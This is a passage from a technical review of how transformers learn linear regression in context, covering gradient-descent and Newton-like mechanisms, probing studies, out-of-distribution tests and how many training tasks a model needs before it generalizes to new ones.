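where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. Apart from $\Gamma^{-1}$, this is the one-step prediction from before. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma also proved that one gradient step is optimal for a single linear-attention layer, and Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, extended this to a layer that has to output the weight vector itself.

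Multiplying the gradient by a matrix such as $\Gamma^{-1}$ before taking the step is called preconditioning. Suppose there are two unrelated inputs with variances 4 and 0.25, and the true weights are both 1. With many examples, the average of $y_i x_i$ is close to $(4, 0.25)$. No single step size can turn this into $(1, 1)$, so one step without preconditioning fails however much data the prompt contains. Dividing the first component by 4 and the second by 0.25 recovers the true weights, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ does almost exactly that when $N$ is large.

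For shorter prompts, the trace term in $\Gamma$ makes the step smaller. With $N = 10$, the layer divides the two components by 4.825 and 0.7, so on average it recovers weights of 0.83 and 0.36. It shrinks the second weight more because ten examples give little information about the effect of an input that barely varies. Ridge regression shrinks weights for much the same reason, but it uses the inputs in the current prompt, while $\Gamma$ is fixed in training and reflects only what inputs were like on average.

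This makes the layer tolerant of some changes but not others. Zhang and colleagues show that it can handle noisy outputs, unusual weight vectors and, given enough examples, queries from a different distribution. But if all the inputs triple in size, the average of $y_i x_i$ grows ninefold while $\Gamma$ stays the same, so the implied weights are nine times too large. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this for a single layer, though large transformers with softmax attention were more robust.

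One step of gradient descent is inaccurate even on prompts like those used in training. For standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions, the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ reduces to a step size of $N/(N+d+1)$. A calculation in Huang and colleagues implies that a fraction $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ of the error then remains. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, that is 34%. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 in the same setting. Longer prompts at test time help only up to a point, because the layer keeps the step size it learned in training. With unlimited examples, the layer trained on 40 would still recover only 66% of each weight, leaving an error of 12%.

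Getting close to least squares therefore takes several steps, and so several layers, for which the theory is less complete. Ahn and colleagues prove that $L$ layers of a restricted form carry out exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, each with its own matrix. For two such layers with symmetric matrices and standard normal inputs, they identify an optimum in which each input coordinate has its own step size. For deeper models, they show only that certain preconditioned methods, including GD++, correspond to critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. A critical point need not be the best solution, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches one. Their three-layer experiments did recover the predicted structure, with a loss close to zero.

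Using the same weights in every layer can change the optimum. Ott's (2025) master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, analysed two identical layers with two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples per prompt, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, so the model's update is no longer just a rescaled step down the slope of the loss.

### When zero is the wrong place to start

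All these results assume that the weight vectors average to zero over the training tasks, which makes $w = 0$ a sensible first guess. The 0 in the query token's output slot represents that guess. Real families of tasks probably have something in common, so a different starting point may be better. If the weights in the three-point problem averaged 1.5, for example, starting there would take the first step from 1.5 to 1.8 and give a prediction of 5.4, much closer to 6 than the 3.6 reached by starting at zero.

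Linear attention alone can't start gradient descent from the mean weight vector. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, trained single layers with different numbers of heads on tasks whose weight vectors had a non-zero mean, again with 10 inputs and 10 examples. Adding heads reduced the error until there were 11, one more than the number of inputs, and the researchers prove that further heads cannot help. Even with 11 heads, the layer did worse than one gradient step from the mean, and the gap grew in proportion to the squared length of the mean vector.

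Everything attention adds to the query's slot is a sum over the examples. A starting guess of $w^* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, where $w^*$ is the mean weight vector, does not depend on the examples, so the layer can only approximate it with sums that vary little from prompt to prompt. When Xie and colleagues put a trainable guess of this form into the query's slot, a single head matched one-step gradient descent. They note that a linear feedforward layer can also supply a starting guess, so an ordinary transformer can produce one without this modification.

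Their theory also includes a stronger theorem, that with a non-zero mean, no choice of attention weights is even a critical point of the loss as the number of examples goes to infinity. This is hard to reconcile with the basic identity. With unlimited noiseless examples and standard normal inputs, one gradient descent step from zero recovers any weight vector exactly, whatever the mean, so the loss and its slope are both zero. The experiments with ten examples are better evidence, though the gap measured in them should shrink as prompts get longer.

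### Taking more steps by writing them down

A one-layer model can take many steps of gradient descent if it writes out its intermediate results and reads them back, which in language models is called chain of thought. Huang and colleagues studied a version in which a single layer of linear attention writes an estimate of the weight vector at the end of the prompt, then runs again on the longer prompt and writes a better estimate.

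Attention computes the update differently here because the estimate $w$ is now an explicit token. The attention score for each example is its current error, $w \cdot x_i - y_i$, and the value is the input $x_i$ multiplied by $-\eta$. In the three-point problem, if the model has already written the estimate 1.2, the scores are −0.8, −1.6 and 0.8. Multiplying them by the inputs gives −0.8, −3.2 and −0.8, and subtracting a tenth of the sum moves the estimate from 1.2 to 1.68. The single layer produces the same sequence of estimates as the stack of layers did, but writes each one as a token.

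Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the error comes close to zero if the number of written steps is proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. They also prove that training finds suitable weights when it starts from a fairly specific set of initial weights. In experiments with 10 inputs and 20 examples, the error came close to zero with 10 written steps and kept falling up to 40. Repetition also makes the method less sensitive to the input distribution, because later steps can correct the error left by earlier ones, whereas a single step has to reach the answer on its own. Repeated steps converge as long as the step size isn't too large for the inputs.

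These models, however, were trained to reproduce each step of correct descent paths, so they did not discover gradient descent on their own. Von Oswald's models were trained only on final answers. The interesting question for models that write out their steps is therefore how much demonstration they need to learn the rule itself and continue past the last step they were shown.

In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) calculated how many training tasks and demonstrated steps a simplified linear-attention model with a single trainable matrix needs. The requirement depends on the number of tasks $M$ times the number of steps after the first, $K - 1$. The first step doesn't count because it starts from zero and so doesn't show how an update depends on the current estimate. With $D$ inputs, the matrix has $D^2$ entries and each useful step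 fixes $D$ of them, so $M(K-1)$ must exceed $D$. For 100 inputs, 101 tasks with two steps each would be enough, as would 26 tasks with five. If the prompts have fewer examples than inputs, each prompt reveals less about the rule and the threshold rises, doubling to 200 with 50 examples per prompt. These thresholds are exact only in the limit of very large problems.

Above the threshold, the model reproduces gradient descent well beyond the demonstrated steps. Below it, extra steps can increase the error in two ways. In directions the training data never covered, the model may make the same update at every step regardless of the current estimate, so the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. The model may also have learned an update that multiplies existing errors, which then grow exponentially.

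With short prompts, more training can make a model perform worse before it performs better. With very few demonstrations, the model makes little use of its own estimate, so its errors only add up. With somewhat more, it starts to use the estimate, but incorrectly, and the errors multiply. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same pattern when they trained all the attention weights, on problems with 32 inputs and 24 examples per prompt. It also appeared in a two-head model with softmax attention, although the shift between the two kinds of failure was more gradual.

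## What algorithm do the trained transformers actually use?

In transformers with linear attention, researchers could compare the trained weights directly with weights constructed to perform gradient descent. This comparison is much harder in ordinary transformers because they also have a softmax, feed-forward networks and steps that rescale vectors between layers. For these models, researchers have instead compared predictions with those of known algorithms, looked for traces of those algorithms in the activations, and tested the models on prompts where a general method would still work.

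### Which textbook method fits best?

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions of 8 inputs, with 40 examples per prompt. They measured a transformer's agreement with a textbook method by the average squared difference between their predictions, and also by comparing their weight vectors. Because a transformer doesn't output a weight vector, they fitted one to its predictions for many queries, keeping the examples fixed.

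By both measures, their best model, with 16 layers, agreed closely with least squares. The squared difference was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours, a single gradient step and one pass through the examples with stochastic gradient descent all matched the model much less closely. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, ridge regression matched best. At every noise level they tried, the best-fitting ridge penalty was the one that gives the posterior mean.

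The best-matching algorithm also changed with depth. On noiseless problems, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as distinct phases, but a single iterative method could produce the same pattern. As the three-point example showed, gradient descent that stops early can give nearly the same answer as ridge regression. A transformer that improves its estimate layer by layer, but has too few layers to finish, would therefore also look like ridge regression.

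Width mattered too. To behave like ridge regression, a model needed activation vectors of length 16 for 8 inputs and 32 for 16 inputs. Akyürek and colleagues had also constructed a transformer that solves ridge regression by updating a matrix inverse one example at a time. Its vectors grow in length with the square of the number of inputs, so the trained models must be using a method that needs shorter vectors.

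### Why matching predictions can't identify an algorithm

Training adjusts a transformer's weights to reduce its prediction errors, so two algorithms that make the same predictions on the training prompts have the same loss, however differently they work. For linear problems with normally distributed weights and noise, the best possible prediction is the posterior mean, which ridge regression computes, so any sufficiently well-trained model has to agree with ridge regression. This agreement shows that training succeeded, but many procedures lead to the same answer. Without noise, for example, gradient descent run to convergence and direct matrix inversion both give least squares.

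Transformers can learn a direct method in at least one simple case. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights with which linear attention approximates the least-squares formula. For the three-point dataset, the attention computes the two sums, 12 and 6, and approximates their ratio, rather than moving towards 2 by gradient descent. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), reports that a trained transformer uses such an implementation. The transformer was trained to predict the least-squares estimate, with a Lasso-style penalty that pushed its weights towards zero.

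Intermediate results can help distinguish methods that make the same predictions. Akyürek and colleagues looked for these results with probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from another model's frozen activations. On problems with 4 inputs, they searched for the sum of $y_i x_i$, written $X^\top y$, and for the least-squares weight vector. The sum became recoverable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. As a control, they probed a transformer trained with one fixed weight vector, which doesn't need to infer the weights from its examples, and recovered the sum much less accurately.

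This is some evidence that the model computes a weight vector on the way to its prediction. But gradient descent and the direct formula both need $X^\top y$ before they can produce the weights, so the order fits either. Probes with a hidden layer also worked better than linear ones, so the model may store these quantities in a more complicated form than the constructions do, or the probe may be doing part of the calculation. And a probe can recover information that the rest of the model never uses. Akyürek and colleagues did not test for that, which would require changing the encoded weight vector and checking whether the prediction changed to match.

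### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Another way to tell the candidates apart is to measure how fast the error falls from layer to layer. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues, again with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They froze the model and trained a new linear readout for each layer, which gave twelve successive predictions for every prompt. They compared these with the successive estimates of gradient descent and iterative Newton's method.

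Newton's method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$, and gets the weights from that:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

For the three-point dataset, $S$ is 6 and $X^\top y$ is 12. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$ gives a weight of 1.2, the same as one step of gradient descent in the previous section. The next value of $M$ is $0.2 - 0.06 = 0.14$, which gives a weight of 1.68. From the same starting point, the two methods continue as follows:

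| Further updates | Gradient descent: weight | Error left | Newton's method: weight | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 40% | 1.2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.68 | 16% | 1.68 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.872 | 6.4% | 1.9488 | 2.56% |
| 3 | 1.9488 | 2.56% | 1.9987 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 1.9795 | 1.02% | 1.999999 | 0.00004% |

Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 0.4 at each step, whereas Newton's method squares it. With this starting point, $k$ Newton updates give exactly the same estimate as $2^k$ gradient steps, and the same holds with more than one input. Telling the two methods apart therefore requires measuring how fast predictions improve across layers, because one layer's prediction could come from either. If every layer performs the same number of Newton updates, the equivalent number of gradient steps grows exponentially with depth.

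Fu and colleagues found this exponential pattern. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton updates. Each update doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so each layer multiplied that number by about eight. A single layer sometimes made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers had essentially reached the least-squares solution.

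The gap between the methods widens when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the greatest steepness to the least. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$, while Newton's method needs only about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs that varied 100 times as much in ten directions as in the other ten, and chose new directions for every prompt so that no fixed preconditioner would help. Gradient descent then needed 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton updates, as it had when the inputs varied equally in all directions. Garg's model had done worse on uneven inputs, but it had been trained only on even ones.

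These results make it very unlikely that each layer performs one step of plain gradient descent, but they don't establish that the transformer uses Newton's method. The transformer matched BFGS, another fast method, in much the same way, and Fu and colleagues claim only that it approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can perform $k$ Newton updates. A 12-layer transformer built this way would perform four, far fewer than the 21 that the trained model matched, so the trained model must work in some other way.

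This account is also closer to the gradient descent one than it first appears. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. A variant such as GD++ can be much faster than plain gradient descent because its later steps act on inputs that earlier layers have already improved, so the gains compound.

### Least squares inside a sequence predictor

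In these experiments every prompt is a list of input-output pairs, so training directly rewards learning from examples. A language model is trained to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used tasks closer to language modelling. In the simplest one, each vector in a sequence is the previous vector multiplied by a matrix $W$, plus noise, and the model predicts the next vector. Every sequence has a new random $W$. Nothing is labelled as an example, but each pair of neighbouring vectors can serve as one, and least squares over those pairs gives an estimate of $W$.

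They hypothesized that this training, too, produces a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer inside the trained model. The ordinary training procedure is the base optimizer. The proposed mesa-optimizer runs during the forward pass and minimizes the squared error of a linear model on the sequence so far.

Before it can do this, the transformer has to copy neighbouring vectors into one position, as the earlier regression model did with inputs and outputs. In trained models, a linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the researchers gave a single layer of linear attention vectors that were already paired, it learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly, as in their earlier regression experiments.

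Deeper models used a more elaborate algorithm. The researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each head of a six-layer linear-attention model with a formula that has only 16. The formula described the model well but was hard to interpret. In a simpler description, which matched the model's performance almost perfectly, successive layers approximate the matrix inverse in ridge regression, and the model then takes one gradient step. This is preconditioning again, but the preconditioner comes from the current sequence, whereas the one in the single-layer theory is fixed during training. Both the preconditioned inputs and the next vector were easier to recover with probes in deeper layers.

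Full transformers with softmax attention behaved similarly. As sequence length grew, a seven-layer model's error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed method. The researchers had tuned the method for accuracy, not to resemble the transformer, which makes the match more convincing. But the match is only between error curves, and other algorithms could have the same curve.

They also replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear one trained to reproduce its outputs. When the vectors had enough dimensions, this hardly changed the loss, except in the first layer, where copying depends on the softmax. An intervention like this gives stronger evidence than a probe because the rest of the model has to use the replacement's outputs. It showed that the later layers act almost linearly on familiar sequences. That fits the proposed method and counts against simple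 retrieval of the best-matching past vector, which needs the softmax to select that vector.

Next, the researchers gave the sequence-trained models ordinary regression prompts without training them further. The models' errors fell as the number of examples grew, but remained higher than those of proper regression because of the copying step. In a prompt of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, this step correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$, but it also pairs $y_1$ with $x_2$, as if $x_2$ were the result of applying $W$ to $y_1$. A prompt with $n$ examples has $n - 1$ of these false pairs. The error rose briefly before it began to fall, and least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs produced a similar error curve. When the researchers put a trained separator token between examples, the error fell considerably.

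### What kind of optimizer is this?

The inner optimizer in these models adjusts an implied matrix, held in the activations, until the matrix fits the preceding vectors. It then outputs one prediction and starts from scratch on the next sequence, so no goal carries over. This least-squares solver meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer, but it does not compare possible actions by their effects on the world. The safety worry about mesa-optimization concerns models that choose actions to achieve an objective of their own, which this solver does not do.

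The false pairs are still a small example of an inner objective that suits the training data but goes wrong elsewhere. Fitting every neighbouring pair was right for the training sequences, but nearly half of the pairs in regression prompts were meaningless, and the model fitted those too. Von Oswald and colleagues call their system "a concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that its occurrence outside such controlled settings needs more study.

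### Inputs from directions missing in training

A general least-squares method works wherever the inputs lie. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested whether a transformer does too, using 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. They confined all training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested the transformer on new prompts from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions at right angles to it, and from the full space. Least squares succeeds in all three cases once it has enough examples, but the transformer was accurate only on prompts from the training subspace. The transformer had passed Garg's earlier subspace test, in which it was trained on the full space and tested on part of it.

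The failure can't be explained by the model running least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignoring the rest, either. When Hill and colleagues gradually blended familiar and unfamiliar directions, that method made different errors from the transformer's.

A second version of the experiment restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs and got very similar results. This version is weaker evidence against the model having learned a sound algorithm, because the weight vectors in its training data all come from a subspace. The best predictor for such data would assume this, and would also fail on weight vectors outside the subspace. Restricting the inputs gives stronger evidence, since the weight vectors still come from the whole space and the posterior mean is still ordinary least squares. Even so, the model processes its inputs through a learned embedding, which is never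 trained to encode the missing directions. The model could therefore fail the test because of a faulty embedding, even if it had learned a sound algorithm.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a single layer of linear attention trained on weight vectors from one subspace doesn't generalize to other subspaces. When the training vectors come from several subspaces, the layer can also handle those at angles in between. The best such layer performs a step of preconditioned gradient descent, so a model can fail outside its training subspace and still run a recognizable algorithm whose settings suit only the training data. In GPT-2-style transformers trained on nonlinear functions, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise found that the error grew with the angle from the training subspace.

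Specialization also has benefits. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on weight vectors from only part of a sphere. Those trained on a small enough part did poorly outside it, but inside it they beat least squares when the prompt was short, because training had narrowed the range of likely weight vectors.

Hill and colleagues also found that on familiar inputs, once the examples determined the answer, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, similarly found that transformers' errors levelled off at $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. On noiseless data, only the computer's rounding limits a textbook method's accuracy, so any approximation will look inaccurate by comparison.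 Liu and colleagues found that transformers struggled even to learn to multiply pairs of numbers precisely. The gap therefore rules out an exact implementation of least squares, but an imprecise version of almost any algorithm would produce a similar gap.

The activations just before the readout also differed between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. For familiar prompts they varied mostly along the same two directions every time, while for unfamiliar prompts the main directions changed from one prompt to the next. This difference could help detect prompts on which a model is likely to fail, although it doesn't reveal which algorithm the model runs.

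### A ceiling on the predictions

Even when a linear function has only one input, transformers stop following it once its values get too large. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 models on functions of the form $f(x) = ax + b$. For some, they drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ uniformly between −5 and 5, so no training output could exceed $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$ in magnitude. Given examples of $f(x) = 9x$, their largest model followed the line between about −30 and 30, levelled off at those limits, and became erratic much further out. Among models trained on standard normal values, a 12-layer model levelled off at about ±13.7 and a 6-layer model at about ±12.

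In another test, the researchers drew $a$ and $b$ from wider and wider normal distributions while the inputs stayed standard normal. The 12-layer model had trained with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ | 12-layer transformer | Average of 3 nearest examples | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
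| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

Two exact examples determine a line, so least squares would have zero error in every case. At a standard deviation of 10, the transformer did far worse than simply averaging the three nearest examples. Training on a wider range of values let the models handle larger values but made them less accurate on small ones.

Naim and colleagues conclude that the models don't use linear regression. They suggest that the models store input-output relations from training and adapt the closest ones to each prompt, though they have not tested this. A simpler possible explanation for the ceiling is that GPT-2 rescales its final activation vector to a roughly fixed length before the readout, which limits the size of the output whatever the earlier layers computed. Training only has to set this limit high enough for the outputs in the training data.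 A transformer could therefore run a sound regression method and still have a ceiling near the largest training value. This wouldn't by itself explain the erratic predictions further outside the training range, although large values may also disrupt the rescaling between layers.

### Combining functions the model already knows

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, asked what happens when the function is of an unfamiliar kind. They trained a 9.5-million-parameter model on mixtures of function classes. One mixture contained linear functions of 20 inputs, half of them with only 2 nonzero weights and half with all 20. After 16 examples, the mixed model did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, so having to infer the class from the prompt reduced its accuracy by almost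 nothing. On unfamiliar functions with about 4 nonzero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two single-class models.

To test whether transformers can blend what they have learned, the researchers trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves of one input, then gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two. The model could fit a line or a wave, but not the sum. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially, even at inputs close to the examples.

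The model had similar trouble with rare functions. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones.

A Bayesian predictor would also have trouble with the sums. The training functions had no noise, and given enough points from a sum of a line and a wave, no single line or wave passes exactly through all of them. The examples therefore rule out every function the prior allows, which leaves the posterior undefined. Nothing in training then determines what the model should predict. The same was true for a model trained only on lines, yet its predictions on these examples roughly followed the straight line of best fit.

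## How many training tasks does a model need before it can learn new ones?

Most of the transformers described so far were trained on a new function in nearly every prompt, so they had no list of tasks to memorize. When training repeats a fixed list of tasks, a model can also reduce its training error by learning the list and working out which task each prompt shows. This works well for the listed tasks but badly for any others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks the list must contain before a transformer learns a method that also works on new tasks.

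Raventós et al. (2023) drew a fixed set of $M$ weight vectors from an 8-dimensional standard normal distribution. Each training prompt used one of these vectors, picked at random, with 16 new inputs and normal noise of variance 0.25 added to the outputs. The number of training tasks, or task diversity, was therefore $M$. They trained their main model, which had 8 layers, on 128 million prompts. They tested on both the training tasks and new weight vectors drawn from the same distribution.

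### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

The best possible predictor is known for each kind of test. For the training tasks, it is the memorizing predictor, which the regression papers call dMMSE. It weights each training task $w^{(i)}$ by how well that task explains the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^M p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^M \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)} \cdot x_j)^2\big)}.$$

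For new tasks, the best predictor is the generalizing predictor, which is ridge regression with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ as its penalty: $\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$. Its prior is the normal distribution over all weight vectors, while the memorizing predictor's prior covers only the $M$ training tasks.

Suppose a model is trained on only two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = 2.5$, and is then given the three-point dataset, with inputs 1, 2 and −1 and outputs 2, 4 and −2. The squared errors add up to 6 for the first task and 1.5 for the second. With a noise variance of 0.25, the exponents are −12 and −3, which makes the second task about 8,100 times as likely as the first. The memorizing predictor therefore puts almost all its weight on $w = 2.5$ and predicts about 7.5 for an input of 3. Ridge regression, as before, predicts 5.76, much closer to the true value of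 6. With more examples, the ridge estimate of $w$ would approach 2, but the memorizing predictor would put even more weight on 2.5.

On tasks from the training list, the memorizing predictor is more accurate than ridge regression. For example, if $w = 2$ had been a third training task, it would have predicted 6.07. No other predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks, so a transformer that fully minimized its training loss would make the same predictions.

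### A threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks

With up to about 64 ($2^6$) training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, performing close to optimally on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, much faster than the memorizing predictor's error did, while its error on the training tasks rose above the lowest achievable value. For a fixed amount of training, this change was smooth.

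Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of training tasks when they gave the model more prompts without adding tasks. More prompts per task should make the tasks easier to memorize, and with up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra prompts did move the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768) or more, they moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. The threshold was the same whether the extra prompts came from larger batches or more training steps.

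They infer from this reversal that the smooth change would become sudden with unlimited data per task. This is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because the change gets steeper each time they add data.

The threshold therefore marks where further training starts to favour generalization, and a model can do well on new tasks before reaching it. This may be why Garg and colleagues got nearly full accuracy on functions of 20 inputs from only 10,000 training vectors, fewer than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues later found for 16 inputs. (Garg's functions also had no noise, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.)

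To test whether models above the threshold simply hadn't trained long enough to memorize so many tasks, the researchers trained a smaller model, with 4 layers and a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, on up to eight times as much data. The threshold did not move. With few tasks, the small model first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorization. With more tasks, it turned back later, at a training step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed the turn by about 40%. This pattern held up to $2^{10}$ tasks. With more than that, the model was still approaching ridge regression after two million steps, well past the point where the pattern predicts it would turn back. It could still turn back with further training. Other experiments have examined the separate question of whether the ability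 to learn new tasks lasts.

The researchers also tested tasks that lay between two training tasks, moving gradually from one weight vector to the other while keeping the vector's length about the same. The midpoint of such a path is usually far from every training task, and the memorizing predictor did poorly there whether there were $2^5$, $2^{10}$ or $2^{15}$ training tasks. The transformer did just as badly there with $2^5$ tasks. With $2^{10}$ it did better, but not as well as ridge regression, and with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge regression along the whole path.

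### What moves the threshold

| Layers | Inputs | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| 8 | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 | 8 | about 16,384 |
| 12 | 16 | about 32,768 |
| 12 | 32 | about 65,536 |

In the 12-layer model, the threshold doubled each time the number of inputs doubled. The researchers lengthened the prompts in proportion and adjusted the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. Three points are limited evidence of a linear relationship, but they rule out the exponential growth that a memorizing predictor would need.

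That predictor does well on new tasks only if each one is close to some training task. In 8 dimensions, 32,768 tasks are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points along each axis. Keeping the same spacing in 32 dimensions would take $2^{60}$ tasks. With $2^{20}$ training tasks, the transformer's predictions stayed close to those of ridge regression at every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor's predictions moved further from them as the dimension grew.

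Making the 4-layer model wider or deeper raised its threshold, presumably because a larger model can store more tasks precisely. Widening the 8-layer model made no difference, and the 12-layer model's threshold for 8 inputs was about the same, so extra capacity seems to stop raising the threshold once a model is large enough.

Strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the number of tasks a model needed before extra data favoured generalization. But above that threshold, the model learned a poorer version of ridge regression and made less accurate predictions.

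### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

Below the threshold, the transformer approximates Bayesian inference with the training tasks as its prior. Above it, the transformer makes worse predictions on those tasks than such inference would, and extra training doesn't close the gap. Raventós and colleagues therefore call its behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. The qualification matters because ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a different prior. The transformer has acquired a prior that covers weight vectors to which its training data gave zero probability.

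This prior seems to come from the family of training tasks rather than a built-in preference for ridge regression. When the researchers drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, ridge regression was no longer optimal. They used a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of such tasks as the reference. The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and beyond it more data lowered the error on new tasks towards the reference model's.

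A simpler explanation would be that the transformer does memorize its tasks, but only roughly. If it can't store 30,000 weight vectors precisely, its prior might be a blurred version of the list, with some probability on the vectors in between. Blurring can help a lot. In the two-task example, replacing 1 and 2.5 with normal distributions centered on them, each with variance 0.25, changes the prediction from 7.5 to about 6.1.

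Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring every task in the memorizing predictor by the same amount and choosing the amount that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better when trained on $2^{13}$ or more tasks. In 8 dimensions, a small blur leaves gaps between the tasks, while a large one spreads the prior well beyond the range of plausible weights. The result rules out uniform blurring as an account of what the transformer learned. A more elaborate imprecise memory might fit better, but its prior would have to be close to a smooth normal distribution, so it would hardly count as memory of individual tasks.

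The researchers also averaged the weights of a small model trained on a finite list of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. Both models started from the same initial weights. When the list had about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the averaged model's training loss was barely higher than that of the two originals. With shorter lists, it was much higher. This is further evidence that models trained on long lists reach nearly the same solution as models trained on unlimited tasks. Why training favours this solution over one with a lower loss is a question for later work on memorization and generalization.

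### Tasks and prompts in linear attention

Theorists can calculate how the error of a single layer of linear attention depends on the number of training tasks. The layer takes one gradient step using a preconditioning matrix. With $d$ inputs, this matrix has $d^2$ entries, which must be learned from the training data.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a layer trained on $T$ tasks, with exactly one prompt per task. They proved that when all the inputs vary equally, the excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible matrix, is at most about $d^2/T$, up to constants and logarithms. This bound roughly halves each time $T$ doubles, with no sudden drop at any particular number of tasks.

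The model needs fewer tasks when some inputs vary much less than others, because the parts of the matrix that handle those inputs hardly affect the predictions. If each input has half the variance of the one before it, the bound becomes about $(N^2 + \log^2 T)/T$ for prompts with $N$ examples, and no longer depends on $d$. In simulations with 100,000 tasks and inputs of this kind, raising $d$ from 10 to 100 made little difference. Wu and colleagues describe the required number of tasks as independent of the dimension, which is true for such inputs but not for inputs that vary equally.

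They also prove that the best matrix gives an error of the same order as ridge regression, provided the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts. The proof assumes that the noise is at least comparable to the signal, so even ridge regression can't be very accurate. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for 20 inputs and 40 examples, in which a single step left 34% of the error, because that calculation had no noise.

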